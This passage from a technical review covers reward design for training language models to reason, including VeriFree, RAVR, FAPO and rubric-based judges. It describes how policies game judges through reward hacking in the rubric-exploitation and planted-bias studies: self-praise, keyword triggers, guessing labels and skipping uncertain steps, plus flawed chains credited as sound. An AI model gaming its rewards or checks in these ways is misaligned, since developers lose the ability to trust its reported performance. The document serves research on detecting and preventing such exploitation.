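Solutions to other problems gave almost no such benefit, so the teacher was using the content of the worked solution. It was much worse at recognising errors. Qiu and Agarwal showed it partial solutions and asked whether they were correct so far. With the worked solution, it flagged between 13.0% and 25.5% of those that contained an error. The two larger models flagged fewer with the worked solution than without it. Unreadable verdicts counted as mistakes and made up 3% to 21% of the total, so they explain only part of the failure.

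This result matters for judges too, because a judge has to recognise errors. A small model may use the solution to complete a faulty argument correctly without noticing the fault. The SP3F judge had an easier task, since it compared two complete responses.

Qiu and Agarwal also checked whether the teacher's token probabilities differed more from the policy's on wrong responses, as they should if the teacher's guidance corrected errors. In most settings, the size of the difference distinguished right from wrong responses only about as well as chance.

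They then trained policies with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long trial reasoning before its response. The largest lasting gains came when the teacher was in this mode and the policy wasn't, and they didn't depend on the teacher seeing the solution. After 100 steps, policies whose teacher saw only the problem scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points higher than those whose teacher saw the solution, from the smallest model to the largest. Only the 1.4-point difference could plausibly be zero. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the policy access to abilities that the model already had in its thinking mode.

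The solution can still help, however. When the teacher and policy are both in thinking mode and neither sees the solution, they start out identical and the policy learns nothing, so any change must come from the solution. When the teacher did see it, ordinary self-distillation left the policies 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores, while a variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. Purified OPSD gives less weight to predictions that come from the solution alone and keeps the target closer to the original model. This suggests that the policy can learn something from the solution, but that copying everything the teacher does with it is harmful.

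The kind of privileged material also matters. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. One model, the examiner, builds a question by following searches from one fact to another. The teacher sees this path, which is roughly the solution in reverse, while the policy sees only the question. The policy learns from a reward for correct answers and from the teacher's token probabilities.

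Zhang and colleagues changed the teacher's material and kept the rest of the method. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the sums of the scores on seven question sets were:

| What the teacher saw | Sum of the seven scores |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 265.5 |
| Final answer | 264.1 |
| Final answer and number of steps | 266.9 |
| Half of the construction path | 273.1 |
| Full construction path | 277.2 |

The final answer alone added nothing, while the full path added a total of 11.7 points across seven question sets, an average of 1.7 per set. The path may work well here because it demonstrates a way of searching that suits new questions. But nearly half of the improvement comes from Bamboogle, where a gain of 5.6 points is only seven of 125 questions. On the four sets other than Bamboogle, 2WikiMQA and TriviaQA, the gains were between 0.1 and 0.8 points.

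### Rewards from the probability of the reference answer

A reference answer can also produce a reward without a judge or a teacher. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a method called VeriFree for subjects in which a program can't easily check answers. The policy writes a reasoning chain *z* for a question *x*. The method discards the policy's own answer, puts the reference answer *y*\* in its place and calculates how probable the policy finds it:

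reward = π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*)

VeriFree rewards a chain by the probability that the policy's answer after it would match the reference answer *y*\* exactly. It therefore has the same objective as a program that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. VeriFree computes this probability directly instead of sampling one answer, which makes the updates less noisy.

The coat problem shows what this reward pays for. The probabilities below are assumptions, and the advantage is each reward minus the average of the other three, as in VeriFree:

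| Case | Probability of 90 after the chain | Advantage with VeriFree | Advantage from matching the written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, right answer | 0.98 | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| Flawed chain, right answer | 0.98 | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| Sound chain, wrong answer | 0.95 | +0.29 | −0.67 |
| Flawed chain, wrong answer | 0.01 | −0.96 | −0.67 |

VeriFree rewards the chain whose answer the policy miscopied, because 90 was the likely answer after that working. But it gives the chain with two cancelling errors the same reward as the sound one, because both end with 100 − 10 = 90 and the reward depends only on how probable the chain makes that answer.

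Zhou and colleagues consider a flawed chain of reasoning that arrives at 7 apples when the answer is 6. Two earlier methods would still train the policy to write 6 after this chain, however unlikely 6 was. VeriFree weights that part of the update by the probability of 6 given the chain, which is low, so the mismatch has little effect. But when errors lead to the right answer, the weight is high and the policy learns to give that answer after faulty working.

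The method also needs one short, fixed form of the answer. If the reference is 8/5, a chain of reasoning that leads the policy to write 1.6 gets little reward. The researchers kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a model that checked the answers raised it to 65.9%. With the smallest model, the two methods scored practically the same.

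VeriFree still depends on the policy finding a useful chain by itself. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit by showing the policy the reference answer during part of training. The policy explains how to get from the question to the answer, as if solving the problem for the first time. The reward is the improvement in the answer's log-probability over chains written without seeing the answer, with a minimum of zero. A second part of the objective brings the policy's ordinary reasoning closer to these explanations.

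The argument for the method uses Bayes' rule. Let *s*(*z*) be the probability of the reference answer after chain *z*, and μ the average of *s*(*z*) over the chains that the policy normally writes. Then

π(*z* | *x*, *y*\*) = π(*z* | *x*) × *s*(*z*) / μ

Suppose that 10% of the chains make the right answer 90% likely and the rest make it 10% likely. The average probability of the right answer, μ, is then 0.18. Conditioning on the right answer raises the share of helpful chains from 10% to 0.10 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 50%. The policy would then have many more helpful chains to learn from, even on questions it rarely solves.

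But "helpful" in this calculation means only that a chain makes the answer likely, so a chain with cancelling errors benefits from the adjustment as much as a sound one. The equation also describes ideal conditioning on the answer, but a model with the answer in its prompt may do something else, such as inventing a step to reach it.

Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B the answers to 50 questions that it had failed eight times each. GPT-5 judged 28 of the 50 resulting explanations to be logically coherent and free of signs that the answer had been provided. An explanation that failed this check could still earn a reward if it made the answer more likely, because the reward doesn't include the check.

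Training with RAVR raised the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, to 40.9%. GRPO reached 35.0% and DAPO, a related method, reached 35.4%. RAVR's lead over DAPO is equivalent to about 11 questions. To find out whether the reasoning also improved, a developer could apply the same validity check to chains that the trained policy writes without the answer, and count how many reach the right answer through a flawed step.

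## Whether paying for right answers harms reasoning, and what to add to the reward

A reward based only on the final answer can favour sound reasoning indirectly, but it also reinforces flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Experiments provide evidence for both effects, and the balance between them depends on how often flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer.

### Evidence that answer rewards improve reasoning

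*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* includes a theorem about GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *p* be the share of the policy's chains that are sound, *α* the chance that a sound chain leads to the right answer, and *β* the chance that a flawed one does. In large groups, the average advantages are

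sound chain: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

flawed chain: −*p*(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as *α* is greater than *β*, training makes sound chains more common. With *p* = 0.4, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.3, for example, sound chains get an average advantage of +0.72 and flawed ones −0.48.

But a flawed chain that does reach the right answer gets +0.92, the same as a sound chain that reaches it. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every right-answer response by the same factor until 90% of responses are right:

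| Case | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, right answer | 36% | 60% |
| Flawed chain, right answer | 18% | 30% |
| Sound chain, wrong answer | 4% | 1% |
| Flawed chain, wrong answer | 42% | 9% |

Sound chains rise from 40% to 61% of all responses, as the theorem predicts, but a third of the right answers still come from flawed chains. To lower that share, the policy has to learn something that applies across questions, for example that taking a discount from the original price usually gives a wrong answer.

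Experiments suggest that training on answer rewards can improve reasoning. Yue and colleagues had proposed in 2025 that it adds no new reasoning, because the base model solves as many problems as the trained one if both get enough attempts. The researchers who proved the theorem repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-32B and a trained version of it, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model caught up when only final answers counted, but when the chain of reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts tested. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

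They also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that had sound reasoning chains. This share rose from the first steps onward, so training did more than make right answers more frequent. On hard questions, the share rose more slowly than accuracy. On easy ones, accuracy was close to 100% for most questions after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. By then an answer reward could do little to correct the flaws, because a group with only right answers produces no advantages.

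An eight-billion-parameter model judged each of these chains several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Training also changes how a policy writes, so part of the rise could come from chains that only look better to this judge.

### Evidence that flawed chains persist

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. They counted a response as flawed if it reached the right answer but contained a logically invalid step, and used Qwen3-32B to find such steps. In three models, 20% to 40% of right-answer responses were flawed. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30%. The flawed share also stays constant in the table above, where training scales up all right answers equally.

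The two studies used different policies and judges, which may explain why the share of sound chains rose in only one. The share also depends on how "sound" is defined, because a chain that corrects its own error still contains an invalid step.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether rewarding right answers with flawed reasoning limits how much a policy improves. They gave these answers the same reward as wrong ones. The policy improved more slowly at first than one rewarded for right answers alone, but it ended with a higher score on the 2024 AIME problems. They argue that a weak policy can learn something from flawed successes because it has few sound ones, while a stronger policy only learns bad habits from them.

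Their method, FAPO, therefore uses a milder penalty. A right answer with a sound chain earns 1, a right answer with a flawed chain earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, the same 0 encourages flawed successes early in training and discourages them later. The advantages for two groups of eight are:

| Response | Early group: 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Later group: 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong |
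|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound chain | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| Right answer, flawed chain | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Wrong answer | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The sign changes once right answers with sound reasoning outnumber wrong answers. With no penalty, right answers would get +1.29 in the early group and +0.38 in the later one, whether or not their reasoning was sound.

Training with FAPO gave higher scores than training on answers alone at nearly every checkpoint on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, without making responses longer. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning also fell. Qwen3-32B both measured that fall and labelled the data for FAPO's error detector, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid the flaws Qwen3-32B can detect. However, Ding and colleagues also checked some responses by hand, and they measured accuracy without Qwen3-32B.

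### When a shortcut does serious damage

An answer reward can be treated as an unreliable test of reasoning. It passes a share *α* of sound chains and a share *β* of flawed ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of unreliable rewards and use a measure called *J*, which is 1 minus the rates of the two kinds of error. Applied to reasoning, this gives

*J* = 1 − *β* − (1 − *α*) = *α* − *β*

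The theorem depends on this same difference. It was 0.6 in the example, but it is only 0.03 on an easy question where 98% of sound chains and 95% of flawed ones reach the right answer.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more harmful. When a checker wrongly rewarded the keyword "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

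Cancelling errors like those in the coat problem are hard to produce on purpose, so they should behave more like random errors. Guessing is different because a policy can do it on any question. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Helff and colleagues in which models had to find a logical rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. Models trained with answer rewards listed the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions carry a similar risk because even a random guess is often right.

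Proofs have no final answer to reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write proofs and to check them. A trained verifier looks for problems in each proof, and a further check, called meta-verification, reduces the number of nonexistent problems the verifier reports. The developers alternate between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof writer, and they use extra computation to label proofs that are hard to check. The model did well on competition mathematics. R-Align checks a judge's reasons for a similar purpose, but it compares them with a gold judgment.

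### A rubric drawn from the hidden material

A rubric can make a false step cost something even when the answer is right. If *z*ⱼ is the fraction of criterion *j*'s weight *w*ⱼ that the judge awards, and *W* is the total weight, the difference in reward between two responses under Bhattarai and colleagues' method is

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = Σ (*w*ⱼ / *W*) × [*z*ⱼ(A) − *z*ⱼ(B)]

The two coat responses that end in 90 differ only on the discount step, which costs the flawed one 0.4.

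A flaw lowers the score by the weight of the criteria it makes the response fail, so a false statement that no criterion covers has no effect. If the sound response went on to claim that a 25% rise followed by a 25% cut restores the original price, it would still score 1.0.

Splitting the score into criteria also averages out some of the judge's random errors. If the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total falls by a factor of *W*² / Σ *w*ⱼ². For weights of 3, 4 and 3, that factor is 100 / 34, or about 2.9. A bias that affects every criterion, such as a preference for long responses, doesn't average out.

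Bhattarai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to write about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, which saw the rubric and the source passage. On new questions, the policy's rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents gave 41.8%. The policy also improved on four outside tests:

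| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The policy started at chance on GPQA, which is 25% with four options, so some of its apparently large gains could come from better handling of the question format. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the gain is 16 more right answers.

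The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric or the hidden passage, because it includes no comparison with a judge that gave a single overall score or one that worked without the passage. Bhattarai and colleagues did only one training run and didn't evaluate the fine-tuned model on the outside tests. The same judge scored the policy during training and in the final evaluation, so some of the rise to 71.7% may come from responses that exploit the judge. They acknowledge most of these gaps. They also didn't measure whether right answers on the outside tests came from sounder reasoning.

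### How policies exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of exploitation. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular checkpoints, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded Qwen's responses with the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three graders rejected.

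With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied.
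- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

The coat rubric could lead to the first mistake if one criterion combined two steps, such as "finds the raised price and takes the discount from it". A judge could then mistakenly give the flawed chain full credit for only finding the price. Giving each step its own criterion makes this less likely.

A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and had the three strong models compare it with the untrained policy. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubrics, but chose the untrained one on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

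The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving things out. The policy learned to write longer responses with more claims, more of which were false. This link is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't train a policy with a better-balanced rubric. The preferences also come from language models, which may dislike length more than a patient or doctor would. A rubric drawn from a worked solution could easily have the same imbalance, since it is natural to turn each line of the solution into something the response must contain. One remedy to test is a heavily weighted criterion that deducts points for any false step.

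Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploitation by planting a known bias in the reward. Their environment, CHERRL, uses

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × *b*

where *b* is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response by itself. The researchers could then follow the ordinary score separately and see when the policy began to chase the bonus.

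Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones. This is a concern for judges that reward resemblance to the reference solution, because the numbers and phrases in that solution are probably more common in responses with right answers from the start.

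The damage was clear on tests related to the training. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics to grade medical conversations, a policy trained on medical questions scored 47.4 without the planted bonus for self-praise and 36.1 with it, below the untrained model's 42.8. But a policy that had learned to praise itself while training on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. The policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have chosen the wrong policy.

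### A separate judge for the reasoning

A developer can also leave the answer to a program or an answer-only judge and ask another judge only about the steps. FAPO works this way. Ding and colleagues first found that many existing models were too critical and flagged harmless things, such as fractions that the policy hadn't simplified. They therefore trained a four-billion-parameter model to find the first false step in responses with right answers. It earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it correctly called a response flawed, it also lost

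|predicted position − true position of the first error| / number of steps

A detector that guessed "flawed" and pointed at the wrong line would therefore receive a lower reward than one that found the error. The trained detector outperformed Qwen3-32B, the model that supplied its labels, and added less than 20% to the training time.

The reward can still favor sound reasoning when the detector makes mistakes, as long as the detector is right often enough. For example, if it flags 80% of flawed chains and 20% of sound ones, a right answer under FAPO's rewards earns an average of 0.8 with a sound chain and 0.2 with a flawed one. The policy can exploit the detector's mistakes if they depend on how the response looks, but not if they are random.

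Ding and colleagues saw this with another reward, based on the share of steps before the first detected error. The policy learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the others. Its scores rose at first and then stalled. A reward for reasoning should therefore treat a missing step as a flaw, and partial credit for a correct beginning is risky.

In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to notice false assumptions in questions about images. They added a reasoning judge to the usual rewards for format and answer. The judge scored whether the policy's reasoning was coherent, relevant and consistent with its conclusion. The policy's main score rose from 75.9% to 79.5%, but the judge's contribution is unknown because they also fine-tuned the policy on worked examples and ran no version without the judge.

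Hiding the reference answer from the reasoning judge doesn't stop it from matching answers. Removing the final answer line from the response helps only a little if the last step, such as "100 − 10 = 90", still shows the answer. Training the judge on pairs of reasoning chains that end in the same answer is a better safeguard.

### Hidden material as guidance

A judge may need help to assess difficult reasoning. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt that gives the judge help without requiring the judge to follow it. Their policies act for a user, for example by sending messages, and were trained to include what the task needs without revealing private details. For each task, at least two people had compared two existing responses, marked what each one leaked or left out, and explained their preference.

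The judge's prompt contains:

1. The task, including the user's instruction and the information available to the policy.
2. The two existing responses.
3. Each person's labels and explanation.
4. Two new responses, which the judge compares on a scale from −2 to +2.

The instructions tell the judge to use the comments to work out what matters in this situation, but not to assume they are correct, since people may disagree, miss a leak or label something imprecisely. The judge should assess the new responses for itself. As in SP3F, a response's reward comes from comparisons with the others in its group.

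The comments are gold judgments of other responses, but they still help a judge assess new ones. On new responses, average agreement between four strong judges rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions when they saw the comments. The table gives the share of the trained policies' responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything important:

| Policy | Before training | Trained with a reward model that had learned from the comparisons | Trained with a judge that saw the comments |
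|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, so the gains didn't come from a stronger model. When the same judge didn't see the comments, training made the policy worse, so the comments were essential. Tamber and colleagues didn't test a prompt that told the judge to obey the comments, so the effect of calling them guidance is unknown. The judges in the final evaluation also saw people's comments. After training, Qwen3-8B left out important information in 48.8% of responses, up from 41.2%.

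Privacy depends on people's expectations, while a mathematical step is valid or not. The design could still suit a reasoning judge. For the coat problem, the prompt might include two earlier attempts, a comment that one takes the discount from the wrong price, and this instruction:

*The comments concern other attempts at this problem. Use them to see where errors are likely. They may be incomplete or wrong, and another valid method is as good as the one shown. Compare the reasoning in the two new attempts and name the first false step in each, if there is one.*

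This wording could reduce the penalty for using a different method, but it could also encourage a judge to overrule correct reference material. The answer check should therefore keep its strict instruction to follow the reference answer, and only the reasoning judge should use this wording.

### What to monitor during training

None of these additions is safe enough to leave unchecked. On held-out questions with known answers, a developer can record three figures at regular intervals:

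- **Accuracy:** the share of responses with the right answer, according to a program or a person.
- **Wrong answers accepted:** the share of wrong responses that the training judge accepts, with the same prompt and hidden material as in training. If the judge only compares responses, use the share of right-against-wrong pairs that the wrong response wins.
- **Sound right answers:** the share of right-answer responses whose chains pass an independent check.

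The independent checker should be a different model from the training judge, preferably from another developer, and its verdicts should never enter the reward. A large panel of judges provides fewer independent verdicts than it has members. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges together were worth about two independent votes, because they made many of the same mistakes.

People should label a sample of the chains to measure the checker's own errors. If it passes a share *u* of sound chains and a share *v* of flawed ones, the true share of sound right answers is

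(observed share − *v*) / (*u* − *v*)

If the checker passes 90% of sound chains, 20% of flawed chains and 69% of all the chains it sees, the true share of sound chains is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. The sample needs renewing during training, because the policy may start to write flawed chains that the checker passes more often. With 300 right answers, an observed share near 70% has a margin of error of about five points, so small changes between checkpoints could be due to chance.

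A fall in this share doesn't always mean that reasoning has got worse. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 70% while the share of right answers with sound reasoning falls from 80% to 70%. Responses with both sound reasoning and a right answer rise from 40% to 49% of the total, while those with flawed reasoning and a right answer rise from 10% to 21%. The policy may have begun to solve harder questions, some of them by luck. Tracking the share on questions it could already solve at the start distinguishes this from a real decline in reasoning.

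| Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Sound right answers | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Rises | The policy reasons better. | Continue. |
| Rises | Steady | Steady | Training scales up sound and flawed successes alike. | Add a penalty for flawed chains. |
| Rises | Steady | Falls | The policy is learning shortcuts or reaching harder questions. | Check the questions it could already solve, and remove those that are easy to guess. |
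| Steady | Rises | Steady | The policy is learning to fool the judge. | Stop, and repair or replace the judge. |
| Steady | Steady | Rises | The reasoning reward works, or the policy has learned to please the checker. | Have people read a sample. |
| Falls | Steady | Rises | The penalty is too harsh, or the judge rejects valid methods. | Reduce the penalty and test the judge on other methods. |
| Falls | Rises | Any change | The policy is exploiting the judge at the expense of the task. | Return to an earlier checkpoint. |

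A judge's error rates from before training can't replace these measurements. Gupta and Joshi describe a reference-free judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

If the reward uses a rubric, the developer should also have strong models compare the trained and untrained policies without seeing the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Between these comparisons, the developer can use a cheaper measure from the same study. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and calculated how much less likely those responses were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Within each of their four runs, the measure closely followed the score from the three strong models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped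 shrinking midway through training, while the reward kept rising to the end. The measure can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it only tracks how well the policy has learned to follow it.
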